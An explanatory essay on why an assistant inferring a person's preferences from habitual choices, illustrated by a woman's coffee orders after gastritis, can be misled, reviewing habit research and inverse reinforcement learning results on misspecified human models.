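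An interruption would distinguish a habit that stores a cached value from one that is value-free. Suppose the café's coffee machine had broken down for ten working days before the gastritis, and Ana had drunk tea instead. The cached value of coffee would still have been 10, and she would have gone back to coffee as soon as the machine worked. A value-free habit would have shifted to tea by then, with 0.65 for tea and 0.35 for coffee. Acting from that habit alone, she would have kept ordering tea even though coffee was still better for her.

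A cached value can also lag behind an improvement. After seven painful cups, Ana switches to tea, and the cached value of coffee stays at 5.8 because she no longer tries it. If her stomach heals, she may never find out, and her tea drinking would then be evidence of her past illness. If she sometimes chose at random, an occasional coffee would raise the cached value again, and her habit would eventually catch up.

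These lags also depend heavily on the learning rate, which nobody has measured for orders like Ana's. Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.04 in their simulations, at which she would need 17 teas. They note that *Habits without Values* used much smaller rates, such as 0.001. At that rate, a full-strength habit would take 693 deliberate teas to overturn, or nearly three years of working mornings. Habits also form more slowly at lower rates, so a coffee habit only a few months old would still be weak.

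### Stale popcorn

The best-known field test of how habits respond to a drop in value took place in a campus cinema. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave 98 people each a box of popcorn and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Half the boxes, chosen at random, held hour-old popcorn, and the rest held week-old popcorn. Afterward, the researchers weighed the leftovers and asked people how often they ate popcorn at the movies.

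People who rarely ate popcorn at the movies ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale than when it was fresh, and people with moderate habits ate about 20 points less. People with strong habits ate about 63 percent of the box in both cases, even though they rated the stale popcorn as worse, just as other people did.

The researchers also ran the test with 60 people watching music videos in a meeting room, where those with strong popcorn habits ate about 23 points less of the stale popcorn. In a second experiment, back in a cinema, people with strong habits ignored staleness only when they ate with their dominant hand. Using the other hand apparently interrupted the automatic sequence and let them act on what they thought of the popcorn.

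The evidence is less clear than its fame suggests. Strong-habit eaters in the cinema ate about 10 points less of the stale popcorn, but the study was too small to distinguish that difference from zero or from the 23-point difference in the meeting room. Even the fresh popcorn was not especially well liked, with an average rating of 3.6 out of 7.

*On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* (De Houwer, 2019) suggests instead that regular popcorn eaters may feel a film is incomplete without popcorn, and put up with a bad taste to have the whole experience. This would also explain the result in the meeting room, where there was no film to complete. It explains the second experiment less well, since people eating with their non-dominant hand were still at the movies, though the awkwardness might have made popcorn less worth the trouble. Similarly, Ana might buy coffee mainly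 for ten minutes in the café with a warm cup. An assistant that measured the value of the order by the taste and the pain would then overlook her main reason for buying it.

The result fits a value-free habit somewhat better than a cached value. People take many handfuls in 15 minutes, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the cached value of reaching into the box should fall noticeably in that time. But with a lower learning rate, after years of decent popcorn, the value would hardly change in one sitting.

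The study also gives a reason not to rely on people's explanations. In a pilot study, 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the movies because it tasted good, or something similar. Taste may have been why they started. Wood and Neal note that people can infer goals from habits, so if the assistant asks Ana whether she likes coffee, she might say yes partly because she always orders it.

### Gyms, hospital sinks and diaries

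The data an assistant would see is closer to large behavioral records than to the weight of a box of popcorn. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and more than 40 million of hand-washing in hospitals. According to the Chen Institute's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*, the gym data covered over 30,000 members across four years, and the hospital data covered some 3,000 staff across almost 100 shifts.

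For each person, the researchers trained a model to predict the behavior from its context, such as the day of the week, and treated rising predictability as a sign that a habit was forming. Gym habits typically took months to form, and hand-washing habits took weeks. According to Caltech's release about the study, 69 percent of gymgoers were more likely to go on the same days of the week.

Predictable gymgoers also responded less to a program designed to increase attendance, as one would expect if habits are insensitive to changes in reward. But a person who already goes whenever she can has less room to respond, and someone with a fixed work schedule will be predictable even if she makes a new decision each time, so regular attendance alone doesn't establish a habit.

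The hospital workers show that a regular action may reveal little about a person's preferences. The data begin when their employers introduced badges that recorded hand-washing. A nurse who washed her hands at nearly every opportunity may have been protecting patients, or following a rule because the badge recorded whether she did. We can't tell which from the data alone. Some workers may also have had the habit before the badges arrived.

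Studies of new habits suggest that repetition matters more than enjoyment. *Effects of behavioral performance, intrinsic reward value, and context stability* followed people who were trying to fill half their dinner plate with vegetables. People who did so more often or in a more stable context developed stronger habits. Finding it rewarding was also associated with habit strength, but the association was significantly weaker. These results come from comparisons between people, and a good or bad day did not predict a person's habit strength the next day.

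Predicting a habitual action is easier than learning about reward from it. In two trials on toothbrushing, *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* found that each person's calculated habit strength predicted the next day's brushing better than a survey of their attitudes, but no better than simple summaries of how often they had brushed before. This makes sense if habit strength is little more than a weighted count of past actions.

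How much of daily life counts as habitual depends on how researchers define habit. In 2002 Wood and colleagues asked people to report hourly what they were doing, and counted an action as habitual if they did it almost every day in a stable context. *Habits* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) concludes from such diary studies that much everyday action is habitual repetition. But Ana would meet the 2002 definition even if she thought carefully about every order.

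Rebar and colleagues (2025) instead prompted people on their phones and asked what had led to the action they were doing. People reported doing most things out of habit, and most of those habitual actions also matched their intentions. That is encouraging for an assistant that copies habits, and it is consistent with the argument of Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) that a habit can serve a person's goals even when a situation triggers it regardless of them. But the result depends on people noticing what prompted them, and it is an average over ordinary moments such as getting dressed, so it does not show how often a habit still matches a person's intentions after a diagnosis.

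### Present value, past value and past circumstances

Ana's habit is good evidence of what she values now if she chose freely while it formed and little has changed since. Her coffee order met both conditions until she developed gastritis. The evidence is stronger if a bad result would be immediate and obvious, because she could then notice it and adjust, whether a cached value or a plan drives her choice. She could notice if coffee caused pain within minutes, but years of ordering it without trouble don't show whether it is slowly raising her blood pressure.

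If something has changed since a habit formed, the habit is better evidence of past value than of present value, and its age matters. Suppose Ana certainly preferred coffee when she formed the habit, and each month there is a 1 percent chance that something makes tea permanently better for her. If she never reconsiders, the probability that coffee is still better is 0.89 after a year and 0.55 after five. Further repetitions raise these probabilities if the habit is a cached value, because any harm she felt from recent cups would have lowered her estimate, but not if the habit is value-free.

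The past choices may also have had little to do with preference. Ana might have picked up the habit in an office that had a coffee machine and no kettle. A value-free coffee habit would be as strong as if she had turned down tea every morning. A cached value would record that the coffee was good, but not how it compared with tea. In either case, her orders would reflect what the office kitchen offered, so an assistant that saw only those orders could not tell whether she prefers coffee to tea.

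A change of surroundings can make Ana's choices more informative. Neal and colleagues cite studies in which people who moved house and lost the cues for their old habits seemed freer to act on their goals. If both drinks are on the menu, what Ana orders in her first week near a new office is therefore better evidence of what she wants now than another month of orders at the old café.

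## What goes wrong when a habit is read as a plan

Suppose Ana's assistant can see her orders but has no information about her gastritis. It is given that tea is worth 6 to her, and it has to infer whether coffee is worth 10, as it was last winter, or only 2. It starts by treating the two values as equally likely. Like most reward-inferring assistants, it assumes that she plans her orders and sometimes makes mistakes, so it uses the Boltzmann formula, with $\beta = 0.5$.

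If coffee is worth 10, a planner orders it with probability 0.88. If it is worth 2, she orders it with probability 0.12. Each coffee order therefore favors the higher value by

$$\frac{0.881}{0.119} = e^{2} \approx 7.4$$

to 1. But Ana is ordering from a cached value of 10, and she learns so slowly that a few painful cups barely change it. (At a learning rate of 0.001, three cups lower it to 9.98.) She orders coffee with probability 0.88 whatever it is worth to her now, so her orders are no evidence either way.

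| Coffee orders in a row | The assistant's odds that coffee is worth 10 and not 2 | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | About 400 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | About 485 million to 1 | 1 to 1 |

An occasional tea doesn't correct this. Each tea divides the odds by 7.4, but she orders about seven coffees for every tea, so the odds still grow about 4.6-fold on an average morning.

Seeing more orders makes the assistant more confident but not more accurate. A larger sample helps rule out coincidence, such as three coffees in a row from someone who prefers tea, but it doesn't correct a false assumption, because the assistant interprets every new order with the same formula. If the assistant considered every possible value of coffee instead of only two, it would settle on 10, because a planner who valued coffee at 10 would order it on 88 percent of mornings. That is an accurate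 measure of Ana's cached value, but the assistant would mistake it for what coffee is worth to her now.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general version of this result. If a slightly mistaken person behaves exactly as a noisy planner with a slightly different reward function would, the learner converges on the planner's reward function, and more demonstrations do not remove the error.

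An assistant that only copied Ana's orders would do no worse than she does. But we infer reward so that an assistant can act well in new situations. One that inferred Ana's reward from her orders might add coffee to her grocery list and book her a hotel with an espresso bar. Ana might have planned those choices and avoided coffee, so the assistant would carry her mistake into decisions that her habit would not have affected.

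The assistant becomes extremely confident because it rules out habit altogether. If it allowed even a 1 percent chance that all her orders came from an outdated habit, its odds could never rise above 100 to 1.

### Any reward can explain any behavior

To avoid the error, the assistant would need to know that Ana wasn't planning, and her behavior alone can't show this. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The rule can be a bad one, so a habit counts as a planner too. Their result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which no real observer does.

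Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose the planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. These are five accounts of a woman who orders coffee every morning, sick or well:

| How she chooses | Coffee now | Tea now |
|---|---|---|
| She plans well | 10 | 6 |
| She acts on a cached value from last winter | 2 | 6 |
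| She orders coffee whatever it is worth | 0 | 0 |
| She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| She picks the drink she likes least | −10 | −6 |

All five predict the same orders, and watching her for longer can't separate them, because the observer already knows her whole policy.

Experiments have the same problem. If a researcher spoiled the coffee and Ana kept ordering it, someone who thinks she plans could reply that she values the ritual. A critic of the popcorn study made a similar argument.

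An assistant that knows nothing about the reward function can't protect Ana by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, which is how much less reward an agent gets than it could have. For any policy, there is some reward function under which the assistant's regret is at least half of the worst possible. Suppose each drink could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If the assistant always serves coffee, its regret could be as high as 2. If it tosses a coin to choose, its regret is at most 1 on average, and no other rule guarantees less.

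### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and sensible accounts of a person rank poorly by this measure.

We can work out Ana's policy from any of the five accounts, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. "She orders coffee whatever it is worth" adds almost nothing to that description, so that account is about as short as possible. A sensible account also has to specify when she plans, how fast she learns and when her habit formed.

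Armstrong and Mindermann use an experiment to illustrate how much detail a sensible account needs. In the experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account of those people would have to specify the size of the effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

We can't even tell whether Ana likes coffee by choosing the simplest account of her behavior. If we take any account, reverse the sign of every reward and assume she pursues the opposite of what she wants, the new account predicts the same orders, and the program for it is barely longer.

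The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this objection by arguing that the steps that build the silly accounts are short in any reasonable language. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not rule out the silly accounts. They conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, and support this by pointing out that judgments of what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and even within one person.

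An assistant can't simply rule out the silly planners, because one of them is close to a real theory of habit. A value-free habit makes Ana order coffee however much or little she values it. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that she doesn't care what she drinks.

### Assumptions that could settle it

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. An assistant would need some of its own. For example, it could assume that

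- stomach pain makes a drink worth less to her, which rules out the first account once the assistant knows about the gastritis;
- a choice she has thought about shows what she wants better than a quick one does;
- a drink is worth the same to her on any street, so a difference between her orders on two streets comes from something other than its value.

Each assumption could be wrong about Ana. For instance, she may really enjoy coffee more at the café than at home. A designer could check the assumptions against cases where we are confident about what someone wants, but that confidence depends on assumptions too.

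Another option is to assume less and accept a vaguer answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires only a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behavior, and looks for the set of reward functions that fit. If Ana may lose up to 4 a morning and tea is worth 6, her coffee orders imply that coffee is worth at least 2. That is correct, but it isn't enough for the assistant to choose which drink to bring.

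It would also help to know how a person reaches her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when they are good, she wants the money. If she judges from Bob's manner that she will probably lose and stays in for that reason, she wants him to win. Both procedures lead to the same bet, even though the rewards are opposite.

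Evidence that an order came from habit would be similarly useful to Ana's assistant. But someone would still have to interpret it by deciding which process in her mind represents what she wants.

The Boltzmann formula is a normative assumption because it specifies in advance how people turn wants into choices. Researchers have studied its failures for years, but it is still the usual starting point. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes that reward learning typically assumes a teacher who is optimal or noisily optimal, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that the standard method treats all demonstrations as coming from one model of choice. So it matters how wrong the assumption can be before it does harm.

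### When a wrong assumption is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. They consider an assistant that has unlimited data but is wrong about how people choose. An error is harmless in a weak sense if the learned reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and in a strong sense if the two rank all policies in the same order.

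For the Boltzmann model, a person's errors are harmless in the weak sense if she takes every action at least occasionally and is always most likely to take the best one. Her choices don't otherwise have to follow the formula. For example, someone who orders the better of two drinks on 60 percent of mornings meets the condition, whether that drink is better by 1 point or by 10.

Ana's habit doesn't meet this condition. Before the gastritis, coffee was both her most likely order and the best one, so her orders would have correctly indicated which drink was better. Afterward, coffee is still her most likely order, but tea is better. The condition has to hold for every reward function she might have, so a habit that stays the same when her reward changes can't satisfy it.

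The assistant could avoid this problem by considering only reward functions that make coffee better than tea. A coffee habit is then harmless in the weak sense, but only because the assistant assumes the habit is up to date. Skalse and Abate suggest that the guarantee holds with the same probability that the true reward function belongs to such a restricted set. The guarantee is therefore weaker for an old habit than for a new one, because more may have changed since it formed.

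An error is harmless in the strong sense only if the person follows the Boltzmann formula and the assistant's one mistake is its value for $\beta$. The assistant then gets every gap in value wrong by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

A habit, by contrast, distorts some gaps and leaves others alone. Take the earlier case in which Ana prefers coffee by 1 point, but habit raises the share of mornings when she orders it from 73 to 94 percent. With $\beta$ correctly set to 1, the assistant infers that she prefers coffee by about 2.75 points. If she plans her walks without any habit, it correctly infers how many points she loses by walking. It would therefore send her on a detour that loses her 2 points to get coffee instead of tea, leaving her 1 point worse off even though it is right that she prefers coffee.

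The Boltzmann model is robust to some errors, but Skalse and Abate show that if the assistant assumes people choose perfectly, no departure from perfect choice is harmless.

### Whether small errors stay small

No model of a person is exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that small errors in the model can lead to only small errors in the reward, but don't always.

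Their negative result covers choices on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any record of such choices, they could construct a person who differs from the assumed model as little as they liked, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. However, this person differs from the model only in strongly favoring tiny ranges around the recorded actions, and a real person is unlikely to have biases exactly where the observer happened to look.

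Their positive result depends on two conditions. The data must single out one reward function as the best fit, and the person's choices must respond steadily to reward. For example, an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises must not become attractive again as it rises further. Under these conditions,

$$E\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; E\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

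The left side is the average squared difference between the inferred reward parameter $\tilde\theta$ and the true one $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the person's choice probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the model's probabilities $\tilde\pi$, and $c$ measures how strongly choices respond to reward. Halving $D_{\text{KL}}$ halves the upper limit on the average squared error in the reward parameter.

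Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were shortsighted, still learning or wrong about how their actions worked. In every case, smaller errors in the model of the person were associated with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also had ten people play a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, and the more closely the assumed model matched this policy, the better the assistant inferred where the pad was.

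This is encouraging, but locating a pad from the movements of people trying to reach it is much easier than inferring someone's goals from her routines. Ana's case is hard because she kept her routines after her goal changed, which didn't happen with the players.

Ana's habit fails both conditions. If her cached value stays at 10, her orders don't respond to what coffee is worth to her now, so $c$ is 0 and the formula sets no limit on the error. Her orders also fit every present value of coffee equally well, so they can't identify a single reward function. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when the conditions fail could produce disastrous inferences that nobody notices.

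Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic even about small errors. They object that the data rarely single out one reward function, and that two reward functions can be close in squared distance yet rank policies in opposite orders. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if two reward functions rank all policies alike. By this measure, when behavior differs slightly from the model, no model of choice that varies smoothly with reward, including Boltzmann's, guarantees a small error in the inferred reward.

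This can happen when two options are nearly tied. With $\beta$ at 0.5, Ana orders coffee on 51.2 percent of mornings if she prefers it by 0.1 and on 48.8 percent if she prefers tea by 0.1, so a tiny change in her behavior reverses the inferred preference. The measure ignores the size of the rewards, so it counts this reversal as a complete failure. But if the assistant only has to choose a drink, the mistake would lower Ana's reward by just 0.1 a morning.

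Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small mistake about the consequences of actions can mislead the assistant. Suppose it believes that half of Ana's cups of coffee cause pain and has correctly inferred that a cup is worth 2 on average. Her orders fit a reward of 2 for every cup, painful or not. They fit a reward of 1,000 for a painless cup and −996 for a painful one equally well, because the average is the same. If 51 percent of cups actually cause pain, an average cup is still worth 2 under the first reward function but about −18 under the second.

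It is implausible that a cup of coffee is worth 1,000 to Ana, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions might avoid such results. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues mostly studied ordinary mistakes with simple rewards, while Skalse and Abate looked for guarantees that cover every conceivable reward function.

Ruling out extreme rewards doesn't help much with habit, however. Ana's cached value dates from when coffee didn't hurt her, so she behaves like someone planning with last winter's facts. Suppose the assistant knows about her gastritis and the pain, and knows that she would value a painless cup at 10. If it sees her order coffee on 88 percent of mornings and assumes she is planning with the same facts it has, it will infer that she values the painful cup at 10 too. Knowing about the pain therefore makes its conclusion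 worse, because the pain seems not to matter to her when it really lowers the cup's value to her by 8. The assistant might then stop reminding her to take her tablets.

### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

Departures from good planning can also help an assistant infer a person's reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, since nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one. Some simulated people were shortsighted, and others were too optimistic or overestimated their control over events. The researchers then measured how well an observer could infer each person's reward.

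When the observer knew the bias, almost every kind of bias, at some strength, led to better inference than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation, each driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much she cared about speed. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward function they had, so their driving revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who looked three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behavior gave the observer about half of the information needed to identify the reward function.

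Ana's cached values could be informative in the same way. Suppose her learning rate is 0.1, she always orders the drink with the higher cached value, and tea is worth 6. How long she takes to switch then depends on how bad the coffee has become:

| What coffee is worth now | When she switches if she plans and knows this | When she switches if she relies on cached values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The next morning | After 16 cups |
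| 2 | The next morning | After 7 cups |
| −10 | The next morning | After 3 cups |

If she plans, her switch to tea shows only that coffee is now worse than tea. If she relies on cached values, the delay before she switched also shows how much worse. If her habit is value-free, the delay doesn't depend on how bad the coffee is. To infer how much worse the coffee is from the delay, the assistant must therefore know that she relies on cached values and roughly how fast she learns. If it assumed that she was planning, it would take 16 coffees in a row as overwhelming evidence that she prefers coffee.

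Chan and colleagues found the same danger in their simulations. An observer who treated biased people as merely noisy could do worse than one who ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better, which is encouraging for designers, who will never know Ana's learning rate exactly. But the simulations didn't include habit. All of the simulated people chose according to their present reward, even if badly. A habit that never changes carries no information about present reward, however well the assistant models it.

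Most real habits probably lie somewhere between responding to every change and never responding. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what is good for her. The observer sees her actions but not her rewards. If her average loss per choice shrinks toward zero over time, the observer can eventually do about as well as she does by assuming that her latest action is the best one. But it can't reliably learn how much better that action is than the others without a stronger assumption, such as that she follows the Boltzmann formula and her own estimates of reward converge on the truth.

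If Ana's habit stores a cached value, her average loss does shrink, because she loses 4 on each of the seven painful cups and then switches to tea, which stops her total loss at 28. An assistant that copied her latest order would be wrong for a week or two and correct from then on. If the habit is value-free and she never interrupts it, she and the assistant both lose 4 every morning.

Even the cached value works only while Ana's reward stays the same, and the guarantees in the 2026 paper also require this. If her stomach later heals, her outdated cached value will keep her choosing tea, and an assistant that copies her will keep bringing it, so she will lose 4 units of reward each morning.

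## Models that infer the controller together with the reward

If a colleague walks to his old desk on the morning after an office move, most of us assume he did it out of habit, not because he prefers the old desk. An assistant could also allow for habit by including it in its model of choice and estimating a person's reward and the influence of habit together. This method needs its own assumptions, and the way people judge each other suggests some.

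### How people allow for habit in others

Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether ordinary observers make this allowance. In their first experiment, 264 people saw on a map that a commuter had taken the shortest route home either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened, and they predicted which route he would take next. Six percent of those who had seen two trips expected him to stay on his old route, compared with 14 percent of those who had seen eight. The researchers then told everyone that he had stayed on it and asked why. In the eight-trip group, 57 percent used words such as "routine" or "autopilot", compared with 43 percent in the two-trip group.

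Most observers therefore expected the commuter to plan, perhaps too readily. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine runs, most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. When the researchers told 51 other people that the commuter might have formed a habit, these people thought he was more likely to miss the shortcut the more days he had commuted, though their estimates leveled off at about 50 percent. Among 33 people who heard nothing about habits, the number of days made little difference.

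Observers relied more on the idea of habit in a story about a man starting a new job. He hears that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counterclockwise. Observers predicted which way he would turn it on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if the knobs in his home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counterclockwise. In the counterclockwise case, the average fell to 33 if he was also in a hurry and turned the knob at once, and rose to 64 if he hesitated first. Observers also expected more habitual errors when he was preoccupied with a meeting.

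Other observers read that he had jammed the door and trapped a coworker inside for the day, then chose an explanation. When his doorknobs at home turned counterclockwise, 32 of 41 people attributed his action to habit and one thought he wanted to trap the coworker. When they turned clockwise, 27 called it an accident and five thought he did it on purpose. People also blamed him less when his history at home explained the mistake.

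An assistant would need to make a similar inference, but the observers had an easier task because the story made the man's goal fairly obvious and there were only three explanations to consider. The experiments are good evidence that people understand when habits are likely, but weaker evidence that they can separate habit from preference when they don't already know the preference.

### Adding habit to the likelihood

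In an assistance game, what the assistant learns from one action depends on the whole policy it attributes to the person, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out. The simplest repair is therefore to attribute a different policy to her. Suppose that on any morning, habit selects Ana's order with probability $h$ and planning selects it otherwise:

$$P(a \mid \theta) = (1-h)\,P_{\text{plan}}(a \mid \theta) + h\,P_{\text{habit}}(a)$$

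This is a *mixture* model. Only the first term depends on $\theta$, her present reward, so the larger $h$ is, the less we can learn about $\theta$ from her order.

The assistant in the earlier example thought ten coffees made it 485 million times likelier that coffee was worth 10 to Ana than that it was worth 2. As before, tea is worth 6, and a planner orders coffee with probability 0.88 if it is worth 10 and 0.12 if it is worth 2. Ana's habit dates from last winter and produces coffee with probability 0.88 in either case. If the assistant assumes that 80 percent of her orders come from habit, it calculates that she orders coffee with probability 0.88 if coffee is worth 10 and 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.88 ≈ 0.73 if it is worth 2. One coffee then favors the higher value by only about 1.2 to 1, and three by about 1.8 to 1.

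| Assumed share of habitual orders | Odds for 10 after one coffee | Odds for 10 after ten coffees | Odds for 2 after one tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.4 to 1 | 485 million to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 to 1 | 290 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.2 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 95% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

When habit favors coffee, a tea order is stronger evidence than a coffee order, because habit rarely produces it. If coffee is worth 2 to Ana and habit actually selects 80 percent of her orders, she orders tea on 27 percent of mornings. After 50 mornings, the assistant's odds will typically be about 70 to 1 in favor of the correct value.

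Assuming the wrong share can still mislead the assistant. If habit selects all her orders and the assistant assumes it selects 80 percent, its odds in favor of 10 grow by about 7 percent on an average morning and reach roughly 1,000 to 1 after 100 mornings. The error grows much more slowly than before.

The formula also assumes that each morning's controller is independent of the last, which seems unlikely. A woman who orders from habit on Tuesday will probably do so again on Wednesday. If the assistant instead believes there is an 80 percent chance that habit produced the entire run of orders, no number of coffees can raise its odds above 1.25 to 1. Real habits probably fall somewhere between these two versions, so a designer has to decide how persistent habits are as well as how common.

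The assistant can't estimate $h$ from Ana's café orders alone. A woman who values coffee at 2 and orders from habit 80 percent of the time has coffee on 73 percent of mornings, and so does a woman who values coffee at 8 and always plans. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

A choice made where nothing cues the habit gives much stronger evidence about reward. Suppose Ana is traveling and stops one afternoon at a place that doesn't resemble her morning café. If habit plays no part there, only the first term of the formula applies, and her order favors one value or the other by 7.4 to 1, as much evidence as ten or eleven coffees at her usual café. If she orders tea there after three coffees at her usual café, the combined odds are about 4 to 1 that coffee is worth 2.

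### Two reward functions in one person

The habit in the mixture doesn't depend on present reward at all. Temptation is different, because a tempting drink offers something the person would enjoy now. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, modeled such conflicts with a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2. Each system has its own reward function, $r_1$ or $r_2$. System 1 favors some action $a^*$, and system 2 can choose another at a cost:

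$$V(a) = r_2(a) - \psi\,[\,r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\,]$$

The person takes the action with the highest $V$. The term in brackets is the reward that system 1 gives up, and $\psi$ measures how hard it is for her to override system 1.

In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and the kale is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. The donut therefore has a value of −1 and the kale a value of $1 - \psi$, so she chooses the kale only if $\psi$ is at most 2.

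If she orders today for tomorrow, both systems discount the reward, but system 1 discounts it more steeply. With a daily discount factor of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, she chooses kale if $\psi$ is at most 2 × 0.99 / 0.6, or 3.3. If her $\psi$ is 3, she would eat a donut today but order kale for tomorrow. An assistant that models her with one reward function has to treat one of these choices as a mistake, and she may choose donuts on the day more often than she orders in advance.

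Peysakhovich tested the consequences in a simulated grid containing one donut and one smoothie, where a walk ended when the walker reached either. He set $\psi$ to 5, too high for the walker to refuse a donut in front of her. From the corner, she took a detour around the donut to reach the smoothie. If system 1 expected her to show restraint later, she passed one step away from the donut. Otherwise, she stayed much farther away.

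He then applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to a large set of simulated walks, with the correct discount factors. Because walks that began near the donut ended there, the method inferred that she wanted donuts. A designer who relied on this result would offer her a donut rather than nothing, although system 2 prefers nothing. Inference with the correct two-system model found that only system 1 liked donuts. Two-system inference still ranked the rewards correctly under the wrong assumption that system 1 expected restraint, but under the wrong assumption that system 1 did not expect it, the result was the same false conclusion as with the ordinary method.

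Two features limit what this shows about habits like Ana's. Peysakhovich treats system 2's rewards as the person's true goals, a value judgment that the walks can't support. Both systems also plan, so even the shortsighted system 1 would stop favoring the donut as soon as somebody spoiled it. Peysakhovich suggests adding learning as a next step, with a system 1 that is closer to model-free.

We can approximate Ana's habit by fixing system 1's rewards at last winter's values, 10 for coffee and 6 for tea, and giving system 2 her current ones, 2 and 6. Coffee then has a value of 2 and tea a value of $6 - 4\psi$, so she orders tea only if $\psi$ is at most 1. If an assistant knew everything except coffee's current reward, it could learn from a coffee order only that tea is at most $4\psi$ better than coffee. With a $\psi$ of 2, she would order coffee even if it were 8 points worse than tea.

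### Inferring reward from someone who is still learning

A cached value changes with each experience, in a way that depends on the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes the general problem, called *learning from a learner*, in which an observer watches someone improve her policy and looks for the reward function that explains each change. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't apply, because it assumes an expert whose policy is already settled.

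Ana's first painful cup shows how this could work. Beforehand, her cached value for coffee is 10 and she orders it with probability 0.88. With a learning rate of 0.1, the cup lowers the cached value to 9.2 and the probability to 0.83. An observer who knew both probabilities and the learning rate could infer what the cup was worth, even while Ana was still ordering coffee on most mornings. The cached value fell by 0.8, a tenth of the prediction error, so the error was −8 and the cup was worth 2.

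An observer that assumed a learning rate of 0.2 would conclude that the cup was worth 6, and one that assumed 0.05 would conclude that it was worth −6. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the observer knows the learning rate and that the rate is small. A real assistant also sees only one order a day, not the probability of that order. It would need hundreds of orders to tell 0.83 from 0.88, and by then the cached value would have changed again, so it has to fit the whole sequence of orders at once.

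*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) finds, more optimistically, that treating the person as a learner is usually enough for good inference, even if the observer gets the parameters of her learning wrong. Assuming that a learner's behavior is settled makes inference worse. The paper also shows that a learner's behavior can reveal differences between rewards that settled behavior can't, as Ana's delay in switching to tea would.

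#### Helping a learner

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied an observer that also acts in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs the person has to discover, like a row of slot machines. In their version, the person suggests an option in each round, a robot decides which option she gets, and she experiences the reward. The robot sees her suggestions but never the rewards.

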